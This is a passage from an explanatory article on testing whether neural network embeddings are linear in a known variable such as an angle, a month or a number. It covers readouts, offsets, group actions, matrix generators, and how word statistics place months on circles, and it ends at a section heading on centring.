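# Testing whether a learned embedding is linear in a known variable

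## What it means for an embedding to be linear in a variable

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list at a chosen layer is a vector called the input's embedding at that layer, and it often has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Training sets the network's weights, and nobody decides what each coordinate stands for. One way to study an embedding is therefore to change a single property of the input and see how the vector changes.

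The test works best when the property has a known value. A researcher can rotate a photograph of a chair by 10, 20 or 30 degrees, or replace the 12 in "The box holds 12 eggs" with 13 or 14. The angle and the number are known variables. Let x be the value of the known variable, c everything else in the input (the chair, the lighting, the wording), and φ(x, c) the embedding. A shift changes x to x + δ. The researcher then tests whether the move from φ(x, c) to φ(x + δ, c) follows one fixed linear rule for every chair or every sentence.

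Such a rule would let researchers predict the embedding of an input they have never run through the network. It would also help with steering, which means editing an embedding mid-computation so that the network continues as if x had another value. Researchers usually do this by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the embedding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) names approximate linearity as the basis of this method. A short rule is also a better explanation of how a network represents a quantity than a table of thousands of coordinates.

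### Three claims under one word

Researchers use "linear" for several different claims about φ. The weakest-sounding is that a linear readout exists: some weighted sum of the coordinates returns the value of x. In symbols, there is one weight vector w and one constant b such that

w · φ(x, c) + b = x for all x and c.

Researchers usually find w by regression and call the fitted sum a linear probe.

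A different claim is that a shift has a constant offset, meaning that it adds the same vector to every embedding:

φ(x + δ, c) = φ(x, c) + v(δ).

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is close to the vector from "man" to "woman".

The claim of a linear action is that a shift multiplies every embedding by one matrix, and that successive shifts multiply their matrices:

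φ(x + δ, c) = M(δ) φ(x, c), with M(δ₁ + δ₂) = M(δ₂) M(δ₁).

A matrix can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates, so the same matrix may displace two embeddings differently.

An embedding can have a linear action without having a constant offset or a linear readout. Suppose an image's angle x places its embedding on a circle, at (cos x, sin x). Turning the image by δ turns the point by δ, and the matrix with rows (cos δ, −sin δ) and (sin δ, cos δ) does this from any starting angle, so the action is linear. The offset is not constant, because a quarter turn from 0 degrees moves the point by (−1, 1), while a quarter turn from 90 degrees moves it by (−1, −1). The angle also has no linear readout, because any weighted sum of cos x and sin x is a wave that returns to its starting value after a full turn, and so takes the same value at two different angles. Two linear readouts can return the cosine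 and sine, but recovering the angle from them requires the arctangent, which is not linear. On a short arc, though, a linear readout of the angle nearly works. Between −30 and 30 degrees, sin x stays within 0.024 of x in radians, so a probe fitted only on that range would look excellent.

Suppose a number x has the embedding (x, x²). The first coordinate is a perfect linear readout of x. But adding 1 to x moves the embedding by (1, 1) from x = 0 and by (1, 7) from x = 3, so there is no constant offset. There is no linear action either, because the embedding of 0 is the zero vector, which every matrix maps to itself. Adding a third coordinate that always equals 1 makes the action linear, since (x + δ)² = x² + 2δx + δ² is a weighted sum of x², x and 1.

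| Embedding of x | Linear readout of x | Constant offset | Linear action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, 1), a straight line | yes | yes | yes |
| (cos x, sin x), a circle | no | no | yes |
| (x, x²), a parabola | yes | no | no |
| (x, x², 1), the parabola with a constant coordinate | yes | no | yes |

Real embeddings contain both kinds of shape. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the months on a circle and historical years along a rippled curve, both in word embeddings and in a large language model. In the word embeddings, a linear probe could decode the year from the curve, and it became more precise as they gave it more of the finer ripples. So a linear probe's success at decoding the year is not evidence that the years lie on a straight line.

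### Groups, actions and matrices

The idea of a linear action comes from group theory. A group is a set of changes that can be carried out one after another. Doing nothing counts as a change, every change has another that undoes it, and in a chain of changes it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first. The rotations of a picture form a group, and so do the shifts of a number by addition, where adding −δ undoes adding δ. Rotating by 360 degrees is the same as doing nothing, but repeatedly adding the same nonzero number never returns to the start, a difference that matters later. Blurs of an image don't form a group, because no second blur restores the lost detail.

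A group action specifies how each change in a group sends each member of a set to a member of that set. The change that does nothing leaves every member where it is, and making two changes in a row has the same effect as making their combination. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) uses the months as an example. The group consists of twelve shifts, from zero to eleven months. A shift of three months takes November to February, and a shift of eleven then takes February to January. Together they make a shift of fourteen months, which is the same as a shift of two and also takes November to January.

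A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each change so that combining two changes means multiplying their matrices. For example, multiplying the rotation matrices above for 20 and 30 degrees gives the matrix for 50 degrees. *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (Keurti, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly larger case, a shape that slides across a picture and re-enters at the opposite edge. If the embedding holds a cosine and a sine for the horizontal position and another pair for the vertical position, each slide corresponds to a matrix with two rotation blocks. Predicting the result of a long series of slides then takes only matrix multiplication.

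A neural network's embedding is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input changes the embedding by a rule that is the same for all inputs. The rule need not be linear, but when it is a matrix, the transformation acts linearly on the embedding. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, started from the idea that a good visual representation transforms linearly when objects in the scene move. They also showed why pixels often fail this standard. A camera gives only a partial view of a solid object, and the object's rotations in three dimensions do not act linearly on the resulting images. A model then has to infer another representation on which they do. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) proposed measuring equivariance in existing image representations.

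An embedding can satisfy the definition while containing no information about x. If the network discards the angle, φ(x, c) does not change with x, and the identity matrix serves as M(δ) for every shift. This special case is called invariance.

### One map for every context

In the toy examples, the embedding depended only on x. A real embedding also depends on c, and the definitions require the same w, v(δ) or M(δ) to work for all values of c. Without this requirement, the claims would be much easier to satisfy. Suppose a researcher has 100 embeddings of 4,000 coordinates each, none of them a weighted sum of the others. For any 100 target vectors, some matrix maps each embedding exactly to its target. A matrix that fits the rotations of one chair is therefore very weak evidence of linearity, and testing the same matrix on a lamp is more informative.

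The same matrix can work in different contexts. If the embeddings of a chair and a lamp trace circles of different sizes in the same plane, in the same direction and at the same speed, one rotation matrix works for both. If the lamp's circle runs the other way, no single matrix can work for both for a turn of 10 degrees, because the chair's circle alone fixes what the matrix does to the whole plane. A non-linear rule could still treat the two circles differently if their sizes differ. If the circles coincide but run in opposite directions, no rule can work for both, because it would have to send one vector to two places. Sun (2026) shows in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* that a transformation of the input has a corresponding rule on embeddings if and only if any two inputs with the same embedding still share an embedding after the transformation. If this condition holds for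 every shift, the rules combine correctly without further assumptions, but they may not be matrices.

Sun also shows that a readout can be perfect even when no such rule exists. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (u, v), the embedding keeps only u, and the transformation swaps u and v. A probe recovers u exactly, but the embedding of the swapped input is v, which can't be computed from u alone.

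Conversely, the offset can be constant even when no readout can recover x. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate, equal to x + c, where c is a number that depends on the context. Adding δ to x always adds δ to the embedding, so the offset is constant. But an embedding of 7 may mean x = 5 with c = 2 or x = 3 with c = 4, and no readout can distinguish these cases.

Tests of the constant offset have given different results on different sets of examples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes analogy tests of GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, which added the offset between two words to a third word and looked for the nearest match. GloVe reached 75% accuracy on early tests and less than 30% on a larger benchmark. *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (2026) reports results that varied with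 the type of change. The experiment took the difference between the embeddings of two crops of a physical field that differed by one operation, such as a blur, added it to the embedding of an unrelated crop, and rescaled the result to a fixed length. The difference transferred for operations that act in place, but not for an edit that would move structure across the field.

### The linear representation hypothesis

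These claims are part of a wider debate about the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in embedding space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that the phrase has at least three meanings. In the subspace sense, the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can recover the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

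Park and colleagues' formalisation covers concepts with two values, such as male and female. A language model has a vector for each possible next word and an embedding for the text so far, and the dot product of the two determines the word's probability. A concept has a linear representation among the word vectors if the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen", are all positive multiples of one vector. Park and colleagues proved that this vector then works as a readout, because the log-odds between "king" and "queen", given that the next word is one of them, are proportional to the vector's dot product with the text's embedding. A parallel definition for text embeddings yields a vector for intervention. Adding that vector to a text's embedding raises the probability of the target concept and does not affect concepts that can vary independently of it. They found linear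 representations for a variety of concepts in the language model LLaMA-2.

Measurement corresponds to the linear readout. The subspace and intervention senses are close to the constant offset but weaker in one way, because the differences need only share a direction and can vary in length. The linear action has no counterpart in the scheme. A variable with only two values has a single shift and its reverse, so the question of what happens when shifts accumulate hardly arises. A variable such as an angle or a number makes that question testable. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems concern only the final layer, so claims about earlier layers need separate evidence.

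Readouts and offsets are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that they behave differently under a change of coordinates. If one coordinate of the embedding becomes ten times as large, the matching entry of an offset also grows tenfold, but the matching weight of a readout has to shrink to a tenth to keep its output the same. The weights of a good probe therefore may not be a good vector to add to the embedding. Converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles. Park and colleagues propose a choice that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles.

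*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that each concept has one direction. It splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state is a sum of a few such representations at a time. It disputes only the first. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and translation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in order around circles, and on their measures these were strong candidates for irreducible two-dimensional features. If the seven days were evenly spaced, "one day later" would be a rotation by a seventh of a circle, which is a linear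 map but does not shift every day by the same vector.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on the definition. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), replied that what matters is that features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling, which a circle can satisfy. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. Observing a circle therefore does not settle what the basic units are. A test of a known variable does not need to settle this, as long as its claim is precise. Lee and colleagues recommend naming the model, layer, feature and dataset, and saying whether the claim is that the information is present in linear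 form or that the model uses it.

### Scoring a fit with R²

No real embedding satisfies any of these equations exactly, so researchers report how close the fit comes. The usual score is R², the coefficient of determination. It is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variance of the target:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where y is the true target, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the targets. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the prediction does no better than always guessing the mean. Held-out R², which uses only data that played no part in the fitting, can also be negative. The target depends on the claim. For a linear readout it is the variable itself: *UniLAP* (2026), a study of robot control, fits a linear regression from a model's internal vector to the robot's recorded movement and reports held-out R². For a constant offset or a linear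 action the target is the embedding at x + δ. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) the score has yet another meaning, namely how well an image embedding splits into a sum of one part per concept.

When an embedding places angles on a circle, a linear readout can have a moderate R² and still be badly wrong at some angles. For angles spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees, the best linear readout from (cos x, sin x) is 2 sin x, with x in radians, and its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61. This readout gives nearly twice the true angle for small rotations and zero for an upside-down image, whose true angle is 180 degrees.

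## Which curves a linear action can produce

If x changes while the rest of the input stays the same, the embedding traces a curve. A linear action permits only certain curves, including the circle and, when each has a constant coordinate, the straight line and the parabola. One formula describes all the permitted curves. It follows from the requirement that the matrix for two successive shifts in x equal the product of the matrices for the individual shifts.

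### The generator

Keep the context fixed and write φ(x) for the embedding. Shifting from 0 to x gives φ(x) = M(x)φ(0), so the matrices determine the whole curve from a single point. Now take a further small step h. The composition rule gives M(x + h) = M(h)M(x). Subtracting M(x) from both sides and dividing by h gives

(M(x + h) − M(x)) / h = ((M(h) − I) / h) M(x),

where I is the identity matrix. The first factor on the right does not involve x. If the matrices vary continuously with the size of the shift, this factor approaches a fixed matrix A as h shrinks to zero, and the equation becomes

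M′(x) = A M(x).

Money that earns a fixed rate of continuously compounded interest obeys the same equation, with a number in place of A, and grows exponentially. The solution for matrices is the matrix exponential, defined by the same series as the ordinary one:

φ(x) = exp(xA) φ(0), where exp(xA) = I + xA + x²A²/2 + x³A³/6 + …

The matrix A is called the generator. It gives the curve's velocity at every point, since φ′(x) = Aφ(x), and it gives the matrix for every shift, since M(δ) = exp(δA). Researchers estimate A from pairs of embeddings taken before and after a shift.

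The eigenvectors of A show which functions of x can appear. An eigenvector is a vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ. Each power of A then contributes a power of λ, and the series collapses to exp(xA)v = e^(λx) v. A real λ gives exponential growth or decay. A complex λ = a + ib gives e^(ax) times cos bx and sin bx, and because A has real entries, the cosine and the sine always come together. Some matrices have too few eigenvectors to span the space, and then powers of x appear as well. For example, if A has rows (λ, 1) and (0, λ), then exp(xA) has rows (e^(λx), x e^(λx)) and (0, e^(λx)). Every coordinate of φ is therefore a sum of terms of the form

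x^k e^(ax) cos(bx) or x^k e^(ax) sin(bx),

where k is a whole number, possibly zero. Mathematicians call these sums exponential polynomials.

The same family of curves appears even without assuming that the matrices vary continuously. Almira (2013), in *Montel's Theorem and subspaces of distributions which are $\Delta^m$-invariant*, describes a theorem of Anselone and Korevaar about the weighted sums of a finite set of continuous functions. If every shift of x turns each sum into another such sum, then all the sums are exponential polynomials. Checking two shift sizes is enough if their ratio is irrational. *Characterization of Polynomials as solutions of certain functional equations* (2017) traces the result for continuous functions to Levi-Civita's 1913 work.

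Testing a single shift size is not enough to show that a linear action produces the curve. A zigzag that repeats every unit looks the same after a shift of 1, so the identity matrix predicts that shift perfectly. But the zigzag is not an exponential polynomial, because it has corners and exponential polynomials are smooth. If x takes only whole-number values, as months do, the data don't determine the curve between those values.

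The restriction to exponential polynomials is also weak in practice when the embedding is large. An embedding with n coordinates can contain at most n independent terms, but n is often in the thousands, and a sum of that many sinusoids can follow almost any smooth curve over a limited range. The classification is most informative when only a few coordinates encode the variable, or when the same generator must fit the curve over a long range and in many contexts.

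### Lines, circles, helices and parabolas

The straight line has the simplest generator. The curve (x, 1) has velocity (1, 0) everywhere, and the matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) produces this velocity by copying the constant coordinate into the first place. Since A² = 0, the series for exp(δA) stops after two terms. The result is the matrix with rows (1, δ) and (0, 1), which adds δ to the first coordinate of (x, 1).

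In any number of dimensions, a constant offset is a special case of a linear action once the embedding has a constant coordinate. If a shift adds δv to every embedding, a researcher can append a coordinate equal to 1 and use a generator that is zero except for v in its last column. Without that coordinate, a linear action can't produce a line through the origin, because a matrix can't move the zero vector. Researchers often subtract the average embedding before an analysis, which can make a line pass through the origin. Appending a 1 after the subtraction avoids the problem.

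| Curve | Coordinates | Rows of the generator A | Effect of a shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | (x, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | adds δ to the first coordinate |
| Circle | (cos ωx, sin ωx) | (0, −ω), (ω, 0) | turns the plane by the angle ωδ |
| Helix | (cos ωx, sin ωx, x, 1) | (0, −ω, 0, 0), (ω, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0) | turns the circle and advances the line |
| Parabola | (x², x, 1) | (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) | adds 2δx + δ² to the first coordinate and δ to the second |

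For the circle, ω sets the angle covered per unit of x. If x counts months and one year is a full turn, ω is 30 degrees, or π/6 radians, per month. The square of the circle's generator is −ω² times the identity, so the even terms of the series add up to a cosine and the odd terms to a sine. The helix combines the line and the circle, and its generator contains both of theirs as separate blocks. Adding a number a to both diagonal entries of the circle's generator produces a spiral, whose radius grows or shrinks by a factor of e^(aδ).

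On lines, circles and helices, but not on parabolas or spirals, the distance between two points depends only on their difference in x. Belton, Guillot and colleagues (2018), in *A panorama of positivity*, describe how von Neumann and Schoenberg classified all curves with this property, calling them screw lines. In a space with finitely many dimensions, a screw line consists of finitely many circular motions, sometimes combined with steady motion along a straight line. One example is (x, ½ cos 2x, ½ sin 2x), where the squared distance between points whose x values differ by d is d² + sin² d. On a parabola, equal steps in x span greater distances farther from the vertex.

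The cube of the parabola's generator is zero, so the generator's series stops at the squared term and the entries of the shift matrix are polynomials in δ. The same happens for any nilpotent generator, meaning one with some power equal to zero. *OliO* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses a nilpotent generator in a training method for time-series forecasting. The network embeds two windows of a series that start τ time steps apart, and the method predicts the later embedding from the earlier one, h, as exp(τK)h + τv. Training adjusts K, v and the network to bring the prediction closer to the actual embedding. K has nonzero entries only above the diagonal, so some power of it is zero, and Park and Lee prove that the prediction is then a polynomial in τ.

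This form rules out exponential growth, and in their experiments an unrestricted K led to numerical failure on all six datasets. It also rules out lasting cycles, because a polynomial that repeats forever must be constant. The added term τv breaks the composition rule. Shifting by τ₁ and then τ₂ adds τ₁ exp(τ₂K)v + τ₂v, while a single shift of τ₁ + τ₂ adds (τ₁ + τ₂)v. These are equal for all shifts only if Kv = 0. Park and Lee note that for the same reason a backward shift need not undo a forward one.

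They also compared their rule with a constant offset by removing the matrix, so that a given lag moved every embedding by the same vector. This raised the average forecasting error by 3.8%, while removing only the offset raised it by 1.4%. These results suggest that the matrix is a better training aid than the offset, but they are not evidence that a network has a linear action without being trained to have one.

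### Curves that no matrix can follow

The logarithm is an important exclusion, because it is a natural way to represent quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. No finite matrix turns log x into log(x + δ) for all positive x, even with the help of extra coordinates. Suppose n coordinates were enough, one of them log x. Then each shifted logarithm log(x + δ) would be a weighted sum of the same n functions. Any n + 1 of them would have to satisfy a relation

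a₁ log(x + δ₁) + … + aₙ₊₁ log(x + δₙ₊₁) = 0 for all positive x,

with at least one weight different from zero. Differentiating turns each logarithm into a fraction, aᵢ/(x + δᵢ). Multiplying by all the denominators then leaves a polynomial that is zero for every positive x, and so for every x. Setting x = −δ₁ removes every term except the first, which forces a₁ to be zero, and the same step works for the other weights. The relation therefore can't exist. The square root of x and 1/x fail too, since neither is an exponential polynomial. The version of the theorem that Almira gives for positive x covers these cases.

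Coordinates of the permitted form are not always enough, because a matrix can only combine functions that the embedding contains. The curve (sin x, sin 2x) is a figure of eight that passes through its centre at x = 0 and x = π, in a different direction each time. A matrix that shifts x by a small amount would therefore have to send the centre to two different points. Adding the coordinates cos x and cos 2x makes the action linear.

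Multiplying x by a fixed positive number changes log x by the same amount at every x, but adding a fixed number to x does not. Doubling x adds 0.301 to log₁₀ x whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200, while adding 1 to x raises log₁₀ x by 0.301 at x = 1 and by only 0.004 at x = 100. Multiplications by positive numbers also form a group, and the logarithm turns them into additions, so the classification still applies with log x in place of x.

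| Coordinates (x positive) | Adding δ to x | Multiplying x by s |
|---|---|---|
| (x, 1) | linear | linear |
| (log x, 1) | not linear | linear |
| √x | not linear | linear |
| (cos x, sin x) | linear | not linear |
| eˣ | linear | not linear |

A researcher therefore has to choose the variable's unit and the kind of shift before the test. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every additive shift by 1.8, which leaves the result for additive shifts unchanged. But it changes what doubling means, since doubling 10 °C gives 20 °C (68 °F), while doubling the equivalent 50 °F gives 100 °F. Replacing x with log x changes the result for additive shifts too, which matters for numbers in language models, where logarithmic spacing is one of the hypotheses under study.

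Choosing the unit after seeing the embeddings would make the test too easy to pass. If the embeddings lie along a straight line at uneven intervals, a researcher can define a new variable as the distance along the line, and the embedding is then linear in that variable by construction. A unit chosen this way is a new hypothesis that needs to be tested on new data.

### Why small shifts look linear

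Even a curve with no linear action looks linear at a small enough scale. For any smooth curve, the Taylor expansion is

φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + δφ′(x) + (δ²/2)φ″(x) + …

When δ is small, the squared term is much smaller than the linear term, so the embedding moves almost exactly along its tangent. On a circle of radius 1, following the tangent for 1 degree misses the true point by 0.00015. At 10 degrees the error is 0.015, a hundred times as large for ten times the shift. At 90 degrees it is 1.15, more than the radius.

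Over a short enough range of x, the curve's tangent keeps nearly the same direction, so one offset works from every starting point. Between 100 and 110, for example, the logarithm deviates from a straight line by at most about 1.2% of its total rise. A test restricted to such a range would give a line, a circle and a logarithm almost the same score. Over a longer range, the tangent may point in many directions, and there may be no single offset that fits. Small shifts in x can still produce high scores there, because the embedding hardly moves and predicting no change is already close.

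Park and Lee measured the error of the tangent approximation for the matrices their method had learned by comparing exp(τK) with its first two terms, I + τK. On one benchmark dataset, the relative error was 0.018 for a lag of one time step, 0.857 for 20 steps and 1.004 for 64 steps, so at the longest lag the error was about as large as the matrix itself. On a second dataset, it reached only 0.430 at 64 steps. How small a shift has to be for the approximation to hold depends on the generator. Even where the approximation fails, exp(τK) still obeys the composition rule at every lag. For a curve such as the logarithm, no exact matrix exists, and predictions at larger shifts can distinguish the two cases.

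### How word statistics produce these curves

Nothing so far explains why a trained network would place a variable on one of the permitted curves. For words, Karkada and colleagues derive the curves from the text itself. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models assign each pair a score close to the logarithm of the ratio between how often the pair appears together and how often it would if the words were unrelated. Training adjusts the vectors so that their dot products match these scores as closely as possible.

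The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the score for two months depends only on the time between them. For example, March and May would have the same score as September and November. Karkada and colleagues checked this on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 25,000. Scores for months and years depended mainly on the interval and fell roughly exponentially as it grew.

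Symmetry determines the shape of the embedding. The scores for the twelve months form a table with one row per month, where each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Multiplying this table by a sinusoid sampled at the twelve months gives the same sinusoid, rescaled, because each entry of the product is the same weighted sum started from a different month. The sinusoids are therefore the table's eigenvectors. The embedding's principal components, its directions of greatest variation, come from these eigenvectors, so each component is a sine or cosine of the time of year.

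Proposition 1 of the paper states this for any evenly spaced set of words that wraps around. The coordinates are

√λ₁ cos k₁x, √λ₁ sin k₁x, √λ₂ cos k₂x, √λ₂ sin k₂x, …

up to a common factor, where each k is a frequency that completes a whole number of cycles and each λ measures how strongly the scores vary at that frequency. If scores fall off exponentially over a distance σ, the amplitude of a component is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²). Slow waves are therefore the largest, and a plot of the two largest components shows a circle.

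Twelve months give five cosine–sine pairs, with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and one coordinate whose sign alternates each month. A shift of one month rotates the five pairs by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees and reverses the sign of the last coordinate. This action is linear for whole-month shifts, but it has no real-valued generator, because a half-month shift would have to multiply the alternating coordinate by a number whose square is −1.

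Historical years do not wrap around. Proposition 3 covers this open-ended case for exponentially decaying scores. It scales the timeline to run from x = −1 to x = 1 and takes the limit of many closely spaced years. The components are still sinusoids, but the ends of the timeline change which ones can appear. They alternate between a sine and a cosine minus its average, starting with a sine. Each has its own frequency, which doesn't fit a whole number of cycles into the timeline. The first few components trace an open loop, and the faster, smaller ones add the ripples.

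### Decoding the date from waves

Sinusoids also explain why linear probes recover dates so well. Proposition 4 applies to the closed loop of Proposition 1 when slower waves have larger amplitudes. The squared error of a linear probe on the first r components, as a share of the variable's variance, then falls at least as fast as 1/r for large r. For positions on a two-dimensional map, the error is only guaranteed to fall as fast as 1/√r.

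For a loop with many points, the proof's exact error formula gives an R² of

(6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/R²)

for a probe that uses the R slowest frequencies (the R² inside the brackets is the square of that number). One frequency gives 0.61, the score of the circle in the previous section. Three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. The probe adds up waves to imitate a sawtooth, which rises steadily through the year and drops at its end. The largest errors are near the drop, where the last value of x meets the first.

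Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, although the proof covers closed curves and years form an open one. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. Training error fell with the number of components at about the predicted rate. When the probe had as many components as training years, training error fell almost to zero and test error peaked, a sign of overfitting. Penalising large weights removed the peak.

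### Months, years and US states

The predicted curves resemble those in real embeddings. In the Wikipedia embeddings of calendar years, Karkada and colleagues plotted pairs of components against each other and found the looping figures that two sine waves of different frequencies trace. A version of the corpus that treated each calendar date as one word gave similar figures for 365 dates. They also found matching shapes in the language model Gemma 2 2B when they recorded the embedding at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

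The exceptions occur where the symmetry fails. In the word embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle because it is also a common verb, and the researchers left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, this displacement shrank through the layers when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which are written about unusually often. Gemma tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar embeddings even though they are a century apart.

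For maps, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states. Because the states don't form a regular grid, the researchers computed the expected components numerically, from a model in which the score of two states depends only on the distance between them. The largest components varied slowly across the map, as they did in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. This comparison is looser than the others because the researchers chose the distance-based model's two parameters by eye and omitted Gemma's largest component, which separated states with one-token names from states with two-token names.

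The theory also gets the absolute size of the components wrong in most cases. It assumes that the table of scores has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative in the Wikipedia data. The predicted relative sizes and frequencies were still approximately right, and a weaker version of the symmetry assumption allows for negative eigenvalues.

In a stronger test, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence about months by setting the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance. They then recomputed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the whole vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted scores.

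Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. In a mathematical model of this effect, the seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects them. The experiment supports a causal role for word statistics in word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is only that the shapes are similar, since nobody retrained it on altered text.

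### From symmetry to a shift matrix

Translation symmetry is enough to produce a shift matrix, even without the sinusoids. Let φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ be the embeddings of n successive items, and suppose that each dot product φᵢ · φⱼ depends only on i − j. Compare the list φ₁, …, φₙ₋₁ with the list φ₂, …, φₙ. Every dot product in the first list equals the corresponding one in the second. Two lists of vectors with the same dot products have the same shape, so a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, carries one onto the other. This is an orthogonal matrix Q, and

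Qφᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

Applying Q three times moves an item three places along, if the list extends that far. The argument applies to years as well as months if the embedding keeps all its dimensions. Subtracting the average embedding changes the dot products of the years, because the timeline has ends, but leaves their distances unchanged. The map from each year to the next therefore multiplies by an orthogonal matrix and adds a fixed vector, and appending a constant coordinate to the embedding makes this map linear.

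With exponentially decaying scores, the n embeddings are linearly independent, so some matrix would map each to the next even without the symmetry. The symmetry also guarantees that the matrix preserves lengths and angles, so applying it repeatedly does not magnify errors. The argument covers only one curve, with one vector per word, so it does not show whether the same Q works for a month in different sentences.

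Most analyses keep only a few components, which affects closed and open curves differently. For the months, a shift mixes each cosine only with its own sine, so the first two or four components still follow an exact shift matrix. The first three do not, because the third completes two cycles a year and the other half of its pair is missing. These three components place the months on a saddle-shaped curve. To preserve an exact shift matrix, a researcher has to keep or drop both members of each pair.

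Truncating the embedding of the years always leaves components without partners, because each frequency appears only once. By von Neumann and Schoenberg's classification, a similarity that decays exponentially along an infinite line needs infinitely many frequencies, so no finite number of components can reproduce it exactly. When the similarity decays slowly compared with the length of the timeline, the first two components approach sin(πx/2) and cos(πx), which together trace an arch. Shifting the first component requires cos(πx/2), which the embedding lacks. The best combination of the second component and a constant reproduces 95% of its variance. Shifting the second component requires sin(πx), and the first component reproduces only 72% of its variance.

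Keeping a third component, sin(3πx/2), raises the 72% to 98%. But that component's partner, cos(3πx/2), is also missing, and the available coordinates reproduce only 64% of its variance.

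## Building pairs and fitting the transition model

A transition model is a fitted rule that predicts the embedding at x + δ from the embedding at x. Fitting one requires many pairs of embeddings, recorded before and after a known shift δ. How a researcher builds and prepares these pairs can create an apparent linear action or hide a real one.

### Choosing what to compare

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an embedding for every token at every layer. The researcher has to pick a layer and a token position, and the choice can determine the result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Probes found a circle of months across the layers at the token for the starting month. At the last token, where the model forms its answer,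 they could not reliably find a circle before layers 22 to 25, although another method located the answer there by layer 18. A test of the last token at layer 18 would therefore have missed the circle. Testing every layer and reporting only the best one can produce a false positive, because some layer may score well by chance.

For text, the easiest way to change only x is to fill a slot in a template. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses templates such as "The event happened in …" and "The contract ends in …" for words about time. Filling the slot with March and then April gives one pair. The template has to suit every word that fills the slot. "The meeting is on …", from the same list, works for days but not for months, so the embedding may reflect the bad grammar as well as the month.

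Changing one word can also change more than x. In the corpus that Storan and colleagues used, "may" occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb. They kept only the occurrences of "may" next to a number or another month, which left 3,129. Their score for predicting the months' embeddings rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

Numbers have a similar problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used only numbers that were single tokens in their models. Even so, the largest principal component of the embeddings in one model, GPT-J, jumped at 100. Pairing 99 with 100 therefore measures the change from two digits to three as well as the addition of 1. With dates, replacing "December 2025" with "January 2025" moves the time of year forward by one month but the date back by eleven. Rotating a photograph leaves empty corners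 whose size depends on the angle, and a network may respond to the corners instead of the object.

The hypothesis is that one map works in every context, so the researcher repeats each shift in many contexts. A hundred sentences and twelve months give 1,200 pairs, counting December to January. Averaging each month's embedding over the sentences would cut the variance of independent noise to a hundredth, but it would leave only twelve vectors, too few to test a matrix in a large embedding. Averaging can also destroy structure. If the months run anticlockwise around a circle in half the sentences and clockwise in the other half, the average of (cos x, sin x) and (cos x, −sin x) is (cos x, 0), so the averaged months lie on a line. It is safer to fit the individual pairs and use the averages only for plots.

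### Centring and reducing dimension

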